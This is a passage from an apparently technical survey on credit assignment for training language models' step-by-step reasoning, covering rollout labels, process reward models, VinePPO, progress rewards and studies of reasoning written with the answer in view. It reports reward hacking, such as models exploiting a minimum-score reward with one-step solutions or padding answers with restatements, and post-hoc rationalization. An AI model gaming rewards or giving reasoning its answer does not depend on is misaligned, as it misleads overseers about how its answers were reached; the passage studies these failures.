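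The two studies of stale data seem to conflict. Velu and colleagues updated their helpers up to 50 times less often than the policy with almost no loss in performance, but *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* found that data from another policy could harm the helper. The results may differ because recent versions of one policy are usually similar to each other.

### Luck and potential

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the difference between luck and skill with a game in which the first move selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last move fully determines whether the player wins. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the outcome, whatever the last move is. A path label rewards the last move of a win on the luck branch, even though that move had no effect.

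They also object to how the first move is credited. For a player who moves at random, both branches succeed half the time, so choosing the skill branch has an advantage of zero. They argue that this choice deserves more credit, because a different last move would have changed the result. None of the established methods they compared, including Hindsight Credit Assignment, credits both moves correctly by this standard. Their alternative replays the game with various sets of moves replaced and averages each move's contribution across those sets. They have tested it only in three small environments.

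Whether the zero is a mistake depends on the purpose of the credit. The zero accurately measures how well the current player does after each choice. But a model that sets up a sound method it can't yet carry out would also get no credit for the set-up until its later steps improved.

### Equally good siblings

The errors so far come mostly from too little data or a poor estimate of h, but tree search adds others. In the arithmetic example, the 10 candidates that Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO) draws for each step would contain on average five sound steps, three fillers and two flawed steps. Suppose the ratings are accurate and the five candidates that the search keeps all end up on selected paths. The five rejected siblings then include three that are just as good as those kept. If fewer of the kept candidates end up on selected paths, even more good steps count as dispreferred.

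This does not in itself favour filler or rationalization. When the search breaks ties at random, sound steps and fillers beat each other equally often, so over many searches the pairs cancel and the odds stay at 5 to 3. But the pairs from a single search don't cancel, so the model is trained on one arbitrary choice as if it were a preference, and it can keep lowering its loss by favouring that choice more strongly. This may partly explain why CPO made a model worse when it had few training questions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

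The choice between tied paths is not always random, though. CPO's search stops at the first step that gives a final answer, so a path without a restatement can finish sooner and be selected. This discourages filler, but it also favours a candidate that skips the calculation and gives the answer, provided the rater does not reject it. Training on such paths would teach the model to settle on an answer before working it out, which is a step toward rationalization.

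### The highest of several noisy scores

A search that picks the highest-scoring step tends to pick one whose score is too high by chance. If ten steps are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Suppose a search scores ten steps, each with a true success rate of 80 percent, by running 16 continuations from each. The highest-scoring step will appear to succeed about 94 percent of the time.

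When the steps are equally good, this overestimate doesn't change what the model learns to write, because the choice of winner is random. It is a problem when a method uses the winning score as the step's value, for example as a target for a process reward model. Scoring the winner again with new continuations removes the error, because the new score doesn't depend on the luck that made the step win.

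Noise can also promote worse steps, especially when good ones are rare. Suppose nine of ten candidate steps are flawed and succeed 30 percent of the time, while the tenth is sound and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A search that tries one continuation from each, then picks at random among those that succeed, selects the sound step only 26 percent of the time. That is better than the 10 percent from choosing blindly, but about three of four searches still label a flawed step "preferred". Because the noise is random, it adds error without favouring steps that merely justify an answer.

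### An evaluator that favours plausible text

Unlike noise, a rater's taste consistently favors one kind of step. Suppose the rater's scores contain no noise, but it scores restatements (filler) slightly higher than sound steps because they read smoothly. The original model wrote filler in 30 percent of attempts, so at least one of the ten candidates is filler 97 percent of the time, and the search will then choose filler. The size of the preference doesn't matter here because any gap decides the ranking. Noise in the scores would weaken the effect.

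The problem would hardly show in the success rate, because filler succeeds as often as the sound step. If the rater preferred the flawed step, perhaps because it looks more direct, the search would choose it 89 percent of the time and success would drop to about 35 percent. Rewards for correct answers would discourage that preference, but not a preference for harmless, useless text.

CPO contains no such rewards. Its rater is instructed to judge whether a step "helps in partially or directly answering the original question", so it judges apparent helpfulness. Averaging several ratings reduces the noise in individual ones, and Zhang and colleagues also shuffle the examples in the rater's prompt, which should reduce order effects. Neither method removes a preference that appears in every rating.

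Of all the errors in path labels, this one most clearly favours rationalization, because it can reward steps that the answer doesn't depend on. The size of this effect in CPO is unknown because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the steps' actual success rates.

### Samples from another policy

Labels can also carry over the tendencies of the system that produced the paths. Suppose the paths come from another model that starts with the sound step 20 percent of the time, the filler 60 percent and the flawed step 20 percent, and succeeds as often after each as in the original example. Its value is also 0.70. Among its successful attempts, the proportions of sound, filler and flawed steps are 0.229, 0.686 and 0.086. A model that imitates these attempts will succeed 75.7 percent of the time, the same rate as if it had imitated its own successes, but its odds of sound to filler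 will move from 5:3 to 1:3.

If both policies are known, weighting each example by the learner's probability divided by the other model's restores the original proportions. Sound steps get a weight of 2.5 and fillers a weight of 0.5. For a whole solution, the weights of all the steps are multiplied together, so a few examples can dominate the training. Twenty steps weighted 2.5 each would give a combined weight of about 90 million.

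The correction for the first step also assumes that the learner continues as well as the other model did. A stronger model might skip a calculation and still succeed 90 percent of the time, while the learner succeeds only 30 percent of the time after skipping the same calculation. A path label from the stronger model would then teach the learner to write a step after which it usually fails.

Whether such labels favour rationalization depends on where the paths come from. Paths from an older version of the same model that was trying to solve the problem mostly add error. If the source already had the answer and wrote its steps to lead up to it, the learner would be rewarded for copying that way of writing.

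## Whether more precise step credit favours sound reasoning

Path labels give every step on a chosen path the same credit, so a natural fix is to estimate each step's contribution and reward that instead. Several methods do this, and most of them raise accuracy. Whether they also favour sound reasoning depends on what they estimate. Nearly all of them estimate how much a step helped some model reach the right answer, so they can credit false steps and fail to credit true ones.

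### Labels from rollouts

The most common estimate uses the repeated rollouts described in the previous section: a program counts how many continuations from just after the step reach the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) calls the model that writes the continuations the completer, which need not be the model that wrote the step. If k of N continuations succeed, then

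$$\text{soft label} = \frac{k}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

Developers use these labels to train a process reward model, which can then score new steps without rollouts. Some save effort by looking only for the first error in a failed solution. They test the middle step, then the middle of whichever half should contain the error, so a 16-step solution takes about four tests instead of 16. This shortcut assumes that the completer never recovers from an error.

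Completers sometimes recover from errors, though. In the earlier example, a model that started (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) with 13 − 9 = 5 still reached 24 in 30 percent of attempts, because it sometimes corrected the error. With eight rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, so the hard label marks the false equation as correct 94 percent of the time. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 2 percent of the time after a sound step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.98⁸, and the label marks the sound step as wrong 85 percent of the time. With a stronger completer, the label marks fewer sound steps as wrong but more false steps as correct.

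With eight rollouts, a soft label has a standard error of up to 0.18. Enough extra rollouts would shrink that error to almost nothing, but the false equation would still have a label of 0.3, because that is the completer's true chance of success.

### What the Qwen team found

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, tested such labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained several reward models on labels from different sources, then measured how well each model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem. They also used a benchmark called ProcessBench to measure how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution or reported that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Its problems include grade-school problems from GSM8K and olympiad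 problems from Omni-MATH.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers when picking from 8 (%) | Error-finding F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Another language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
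| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The model trained on the team's own rollouts was the best at picking right answers, though it didn't beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2 percent. On average it was much worse at finding errors than the models trained on judgments of the steps. On Omni-MATH it found the first error in only 12.1 percent of the flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4 percent of the correct ones, so it made both kinds of mistake that the arithmetic above predicts for hard problems.

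The solutions that matter most here are those with a right answer and a wrong step. When the Qwen team checked right answers by hand, such cases became more common as the problems got harder. A reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 3.8 percent of them, compared with 38.2 percent for the one trained on human labels. (These are averages over four sets of problems, one of which had only seven cases.)

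The team's explanation is that a step is either correct or not, whereas rollouts predict future success. A reward model trained on rollouts is really a value function. This distinction also affects the choice between soft and hard labels, which performed about equally well on the unfiltered data. When the team kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and a judge model agreed on where the error was, hard labels were clearly better. Raising the threshold for a positive label above one successful rollout in eight made the results worse.

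Other researchers still prefer soft labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a reward model to predict the estimated success rates of about 200,000 partial solutions, on the grounds that a value near 0.5 indicates uncertainty and should have less influence. But 0.5 can also be a precise measurement of a sound step in a problem that the completer solves half the time. *SCAN* (2025) treats the problem as noisy labels and high cost, and applies methods for learning from noisy data. These methods suit random error, but not the error that comes from measuring success instead of correctness.

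Having a judge also assess the content of each step helped the Qwen team. In an early test, filtering by agreement with the judge discarded about 60 percent of the data, but the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data, reached an average F1 of 73.5 but still missed nearly half of the errors in solutions with correct answers.

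### Summed scores and thinking without solving

Even with accurate labels, a model can learn to write steps that solve nothing if training adds up the scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a reward model on PRM800K, the human labels from the table above, and used it to train other models. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus all the scores that follow. A solution with more well-rated steps therefore gets more reward, whether or not those steps help solve the problem.

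In one worked example, the first three steps of a nine-step solution plan the work and the other six carry it out. The reward model gave the planning steps high scores and marked several of the later steps as wrong. When credit was calculated by summing scores, the planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every later step received a negative credit. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, and models trained this way learned to write only the plan.

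Cheng and colleagues instead credit a step with the lowest score from that point onward, and give nothing to steps after the worst one. In practice they use a smooth version of this rule, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so that low scores count most. The constant T controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. In the same example, all nine credits became negative, between −0.05 and −0.32, and the first step scored as wrong received the largest penalty.

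When step scores were summed, training collapsed almost at once. When the lowest step score was used instead, training matched the results of answer rewards alone in about 30 percent as many updates. The best model trained from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which also received answer rewards for a tenth of the data, averaged 53.3 percent on five benchmarks. But Cheng and colleagues also saw models exploit the minimum by writing solutions with one step or none, presumably because a shorter solution has fewer steps that could score low.

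### VinePPO and the value of each step

Padding can't pay in this way if each step earns only the change in the chance of success. As the previous section showed, these changes always add up to the final reward minus the chance at the start, however many steps the solution has. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, build a training method on this quantity. It modifies PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that trains a second network to predict the value of every partial solution. VinePPO replaces the predictions with rollouts from the current model:

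$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

The η's are K continuations from the state $s_t$, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_t$ is zero until the last step. The continuations serve only to estimate values, so the model isn't trained on them directly.

In one of the printed examples, the model must find a/b, given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. Its chance of success was 0.4 at the start and still 0.4 after it wrote that it would expand the product. Once it had written the expansion, (2a + 7b) + (−7a + 2b)i, the chance rose to 1.0 and stayed there. The expansion therefore gets an advantage of 0.6 and the other four steps get zero. Most steps in the wider sample also had advantages close to zero.

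Those four zeros have different causes. The announcement is filler, but the later steps set 2a + 7b to zero and solve for a/b, which gives the answer. These steps get no credit because the model always gets them right from that point. So an advantage of zero doesn't distinguish a useless step from a necessary one that the model reliably gets right.

VinePPO was the most accurate method in all four of its tests, which used the competition problems of the MATH dataset and GSM8K. The results in percent were:

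| Training method | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (one credit for the whole solution) | 17.8 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 |
| PPO (predicted values) | 18.1 | 42.8 | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| VinePPO (rollout values) | 23.0 | 46.0 | 53.4 | 80.1 |

The rollouts made each round of training up to five times slower, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. One reason is that PPO's value network made poor predictions. When Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

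These gains are good evidence that precise credit speeds up learning, but weak evidence that it favours sounder reasoning, since the tests scored only final answers. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. VinePPO's estimate is unbiased for any number of rollouts, so its average update points the same way as that of a plain outcome reward. It reduces the scatter around that average. Consistent with this, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose from 19.9 to 21.2 to 23.0 percent as the number of rollouts went from one to three to nine. If a task lets a model earn the reward with unsound steps, VinePPO will reinforce those steps too, and more reliably than a plain outcome reward would.

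### Progress as measured by another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, draw a practical conclusion from the same fact. Adding a model's own advantages to its outcome reward can't change the direction of the average update, so they measure advantages with a different model, which they call the prover. The reward for step a in state s is

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

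where π is the model in training, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of the second term. $A^{\mu}$, the progress, is the change in the prover's chance of success when it continues from after the step instead of from before it.

A prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. One option is to give the original model K attempts at each problem and have a perfect checker pick a right answer if there is one, which raises a success rate of Q to 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the model succeeds 30 percent of the time after a good step and 10 percent after a bad one, a gap of 0.20. With four attempts, the rates rise to 0.76 and 0.34, and the gap grows to 0.42. With 32 attempts, both rates exceed 0.96, and the gap shrinks to 0.03. Four attempts also worked better than two or 32 in experiments that used progress to guide a search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

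In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also reached the same accuracy as outcome rewards with about a fifth to a sixth of the training. The smaller model was the better prover for both models. A weak prover has the advantage that it can't recover from a bad step.

If the model only restates the question, a prover's chance of success stays about the same, so the restatement makes no progress. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success itself, $Q^{\mu}$, which is high after a restatement whenever the prover can solve the problem. In the printed examples, the models trained this way began every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, the model then wrote the right formula for choosing 4 people from 25 but gave the answer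 as 104,005 instead of 12,650. In another, it wrote that it would plug in the values and simplify, but did neither and gave −2 instead of −12.

The two rewards are equivalent in an idealized update that weighs every possible step at once, because they differ only by a baseline. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise of real training, which uses only the steps the model happened to write. So in this case, better credit assignment prevented the model from padding an answer with empty steps.

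However, they reject the usual view that step rewards should measure correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. A separate prover does offer one safeguard that the model's own success rate lacks. The prover receives only the written text, so a step can help it only by containing something useful, and a prover too weak to solve the problem alone must get that help from the text. But a step may be useful to the prover and still play no part in how the model that wrote it reaches the answer, a possibility the study did not test.

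### Scoring actions with the outcome in view

Rollouts are harder to run for models that act in the world, since a website or a set of files may not return to its earlier state. HCAPO, Tan and colleagues' method described at the start, therefore scores each action by its probability when the prompt includes the successful outcome. This scoring takes about 8.3 percent of training time. In the online shop, models trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 actions per attempt, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and the share of "redundant" actions fell. The shorter attempts are better evidence than the fall in redundant actions, which is partly circular because an action counted as redundant if its hindsight score was 0.9 or lower, and training raises those scores.

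If an agent nearly always starts by looking around the room, that action will get a high hindsight score whether or not it helped. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, correct for this by scoring each action twice, with and without the outcome in the prompt, and taking the ratio of the two scores. An action that was already expected has a ratio near 1. The method scales and clips this ratio, multiplies the attempt's reward by it, and compares the result with those of other actions taken from the same observed state.

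Their tests of the separate ingredients, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the online shop, gave these success rates:

| Credit for each action | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparison of actions from the same state, no hindsight | 73.8 |
| With the hindsight score alone | 75.8 |
| With the ratio, but compared against unweighted rewards | 60.9 |
| With the ratio throughout (RELACE) | 79.4 |

Dividing by the original probability added 3.6 points. Applying the ratio to only one side of the comparison gave worse results than using no hindsight, so a finer credit signal can do harm if it is applied inconsistently.

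Comparisons between the published methods are less reliable. Tan and colleagues reported a success rate of 73.8 percent in the shop with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the 66.1 percent they quoted for GRPO. Chakrabarti and Indurthi list the same 73.8 beside a GRPO result of 75.0. Both papers took their GRPO figures from earlier work. HCAPO's advantage in the shop therefore depends on which GRPO figure is used, though in the household tasks it still leads the stronger GRPO baseline by 8 points.

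Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their ratio as a measure of relevance, not causal contribution. It depends on what the model has learned about successful attempts. If the model has learned that good solutions contain a careful restatement, conditioning on success may raise the probability of the restatement, and the method will credit it. The method also keeps HCAPO's safeguard for successful attempts, so a useless action in one still gets no penalty of its own.

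### Corrections from a reference solution

Credit based on success stops working on very hard problems because almost no attempt succeeds. *InT* describes a method for this case called Intervention Training. The model compares its own failed solution with a reference solution, usually written by a person, and identifies the first wrong step. It then writes a single replacement for that step. The model is trained to imitate its original steps before the error, followed by the replacement, and then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning.

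The researchers tested the replacements on 334 Omni-MATH problems that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They let the model continue from different points:

| Starting point | Success (%) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098 | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 0.073 | 31 |
| Those steps and the error | 0.071 | 29 |
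| Those steps and a correction written without the reference | 0.171 | 47 |
| Those steps and a correction written with the reference | 1.56 | 80 |

The correction written with the reference made success 22 times as likely as continuing from the error. In the second and third rows, the error itself had almost no effect on the chance of success, because the model was going to fail anyway. If the tiny difference between those rows is real, detecting it reliably would take more than 30 million continuations from each point. Comparing the work with a reference solution revealed the error because this method checks what the step stated, much as the Qwen team's judge did.

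After the full training, the model scored nearly 14 points higher than the original on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to rewarding a step for being right. Its weakness is that the model sees the solution while writing the correction. The researchers discard corrections that contain the final answer, which prevents the crudest copying, but a correction could still make sense only to someone who already knows the solution.

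### What a comparison can identify

A restored state is the key to knowing what a step caused. Zhang's survey proves a simple result about it. Suppose a researcher returns to the same state, takes step a in one branch and a reference step a′ in another, and continues both with the same model, the same checker and the same sources of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of

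$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the step}\big]$$

A step's credit depends on what it is compared with. In the bracket example from the previous section, attempts succeeded 80 percent of the time after the sound step or the filler and 30 percent of the time after the flawed step. The sound step's credit can therefore be correctly given as 0.5 against the flawed step, 0.1 against the model's average or zero against the filler.

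VinePPO compares the success rate after each step with the model's average success rate. Comparing it with the success rate after a false version of the same step would reveal more about rationalization. In the earlier example, a model that multiplies the two brackets it has written succeeds 72 percent of the time after a correct first bracket and never after a wrong one. A model that answers 24 whatever it has written succeeds equally often after both, so the difference is zero. The difference therefore measures whether the answer depends on the step, but a training method that uses only the average discards that information.

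Giving a model the earlier text again restores the state only approximately. Zhang notes that a model rereading the text is not in exactly the same internal state as one that has just written it, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much they differ by chance. When a website or another outside system is involved, the text may also leave out something that matters.

Without a restored state, a log of texts, actions and rewards may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses two imaginary worlds. In both, a hidden coin flip Z is 1 or 0 with equal probability, the agent's action A always equals Z, and the reward is always 1. The visible text is the same every time. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action:

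| Hidden Z | Action taken | Reward received | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, action 1 would always earn the reward, while action 0 earns it only when Z is 0, so action 1 is better by ½ on average. In world 2, action 0 always earns the reward and action 1 earns it half the time, so action 1 is worse by ½. But the logs from the two worlds are identical, so no statistical method can distinguish the two worlds, however much data there is.

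The danger is small for a model's own chain of thought, because the visible text determines the probability of each next step, so no hidden variable acts as Z. It is larger for agents and for solutions that someone else wrote. If the author of a logged solution had already seen the answer, that knowledge influenced both the steps and the result, and a reader of the log can't separate its effect on the result from the effect of the steps.

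### The fate of filler under exact credit

If these difficulties were solved, each step's reward would exactly equal the change it makes in the chance of success. A filler step that leaves the chance unchanged would then earn zero, whereas a path label or a rater that favours smooth restatements can reward it.

But zero credit does not discourage a step, so a habit of restating the question can survive any amount of training. When a model's answer does not depend on its reasoning, every step can survive in the same way. Exact credit removes the random drift that plain outcome rewards cause in such steps, so the written reasoning stays as earlier training left it.

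Removing filler requires a separate penalty, such as 0.01 for each step. The restatement then has a credit of −0.01 and gradually disappears. But the penalty also applies to useful steps. A check that catches a mistake in one of every 200 attempts raises the chance of success by at most 0.005, so the same penalty would teach the model to stop checking.

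## What models learn from steps written with the answer in view

When a model writes steps with the answer in view, the answer can influence every word. Training data written this way follow P(steps | question, answer), but the trained model has to write from P(steps | question), because it isn't given the answer to a new problem. A path label has a more limited effect, since it can only select among steps that a model wrote without seeing the answer.

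The Bayes' rule formula given earlier also limits how far a path label can shift what a model writes. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, no text can be more than ten times as common among its successes as among all its attempts. Putting the answer in the prompt removes this limit, so the model can write steps it would almost never have produced unaided. These steps may teach it something new, or they may make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

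### STaR and the removed hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) called an early version of this practice "rationalization" in *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in a right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. This part of the method uses a plain path label. But questions the model never solves add nothing to the training, so progress eventually stops.

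The researchers add a hint to the questions the model failed. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hinted prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model writes reasoning that leads to the marked answer. The researchers then delete the hint and train the model on that reasoning as if it had found the answer alone.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the hinted examples raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, and the model trained with hints had also trained for ten more rounds. The hints had their clearest effect on adding long numbers. After one round of training with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1 percent to 32 percent. Without them, the model had to master each length before it made progress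 on the next.

Addition leaves little room for rationalization. The model had to write out every digit and carry in a fixed format, so knowing the sum could help it find the right steps but gave it little chance to invent others. Multiple-choice questions leave much more room, since a guess is right a fifth of the time regardless of the reasoning. Some of the trained model's right answers came with circular reasoning, which stated that the answer must have a certain property, that one option has it, and that this option is therefore correct. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess produce a lot of poor reasoning, and they leave how to filter it out as an open problem.

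Steps written without the answer in view can also be unsound. When *STaR* replaced the hints with more random sampling, the model reached more right answers by wrong reasoning, and its addition steps degenerated into nonsense. Hinted examples also made up only about a tenth of the CommonsenseQA data, so *STaR* can't show what happens when all the training text is written with the answer in view.

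### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Developers often have a question Q and a good answer A but no reasoning between them. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model reads both and writes the missing reasoning R. Peng and colleagues call R's dependence on A "anchoring" and measure it in three ways.

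Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's own words that turn up in the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, \min\big(\text{tf}_R(w), \text{tf}_A(w)\big)}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, \text{tf}_A(w)}$$

The sums cover the content words that appear in the answer but not in the question. Here, tf(w) is the number of times word w appears in a text, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight.

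Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the next token becomes to predict once the answer is visible:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If "add" and "multiply" are equally likely next words without the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer makes one of them 90 percent likely, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, and this position contributes the difference, 0.53 bits. In practice, the researchers sampled five positions per text.

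Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left( \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)} \right)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If conditioning on the reasoning raises ℓ from −2 to −1.5, the score is 0.25.

Reasoning can get a high probabilistic score whether or not its writer had seen the answer. The steps 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6 make the answer to (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) almost certain in either case. The score is informative only when compared with that of reasoning written without the answer. Peng and colleagues made this comparison on long replies to chatbot users. Reasoning written without seeing the reply removed about 0.3 percent of the uncertainty about it, while reasoning written with the reply in view removed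 5.8 percent.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to use what it has seen. Peng and colleagues tried one prompt that repeatedly forbade any hint of the answer, and a stronger one that threatened severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". They compared these with an ordinary prompt and with a method of their own that plans the reasoning first. The scale below runs from 0 to 100, where 0 stands for reasoning written without the answer and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods:

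| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, answer visible | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instructions slightly reduced how many words the reasoning shared with the answer, but trajectory anchoring rose by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking that they aren't. A model that must avoid revealing an answer may likewise have to keep track of it.

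The rise is less certain than the explanation makes it seem. When the researchers repeated the measurement with Qwen3-8B, the stronger instruction raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.4. An earlier version of their work used a different middle measure, based on how uncertainty varies along the text, and the effect on that measure largely vanished after better calibration. They have not yet looked inside the model for signs that it tracks the answer. The results show that such instructions fail to make the reasoning independent of the answer, but it is uncertain whether they increase the dependence.

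### Planning the reasoning before writing it

In Peng and colleagues' own method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, the model first writes a skeleton of numbered steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. In a distilled version, the researchers train a large model to work this way and then train smaller models on its output.

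The answer stays in the prompt throughout. With S for the skeleton and I for the information that two texts share, the dependence of the reasoning on the answer obeys

$$I(A; R \mid Q) \leq I(A; S \mid Q) + I(A; R \mid Q, S)$$

The skeleton is meant to keep the first term small. Choosing among eight tags conveys at most 3 bits per step, so the tags of a ten-step skeleton can convey up to 30 bits. That limit is tight for a long chatbot reply, but the answer to a competition problem may be a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10 bits, so the tags could convey all of it. The second term covers what the model copies straight from the answer while it writes, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge having no useful bound on it. The case for the method therefore rests on measurements. In one, the visible answer was swapped for another and the model wrote again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the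 change in content words was 0.903 with the ordinary prompt and 0.856 with the skeleton, so the reasoning still followed the answer closely.

### The fall on competition mathematics

To find out what such reasoning teaches, Peng and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 questions from a public chatbot site, with reasoning that a much larger model had written from the answers. They tested the trained models on open-ended requests (ArenaHard), long conversations (MultiChallenge), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The scores for Qwen3-8B were:

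| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary answer-visible reasoning | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, distilled | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

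Ordinary training on steps written with the answer in view cut the model's score on the mathematics examination by more than half. Peng and colleagues argue that a writer who already knows the answer reasons confidently and directly, without exploring, and that a model trained on such reasoning fails when the answer is unknown.

They also give a simpler reason, that the training data contained no competition-level mathematics. A reasoning model trained on chatbot requests could lose much of its skill in mathematics however the reasoning was written. The length of the reasoning may also matter, since it ran to only 350 to 380 tokens in their measurements, while models of this kind often write more than 10,000 on a competition problem. They report no examination score for a model trained on the same questions with reasoning written without seeing the answer, so the fall from 70.0 to 33.3 can't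 be attributed to the visible answer.

They ran that comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 questions. Ordinary forward reasoning, written without the answer, scored 45.2, and reasoning written with the answer in view scored 44.0. With a different model as teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer therefore did little harm on open-ended requests.

The remedies are better evidence that how the steps are written matters, because all the methods used the same kind of questions. The distilled skeleton method recovered about 30 percent of the model's loss on the exam, but the exam has only 30 problems, so this amounts to about three problems. The undistilled version recovered two. As printed, the training formulas for the distilled version also include the answer in the student's inputs, which makes it harder to tell which part of the method helped.

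### A comparison within mathematics

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, supply the missing comparison. They worked with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and with competition-style problems. From these they built two sets of 800 responses, all with right answers. The model wrote one set from the question alone and the other with a full solution in its prompt. Accuracy after training on each set, in percent, was:

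| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written from the question alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

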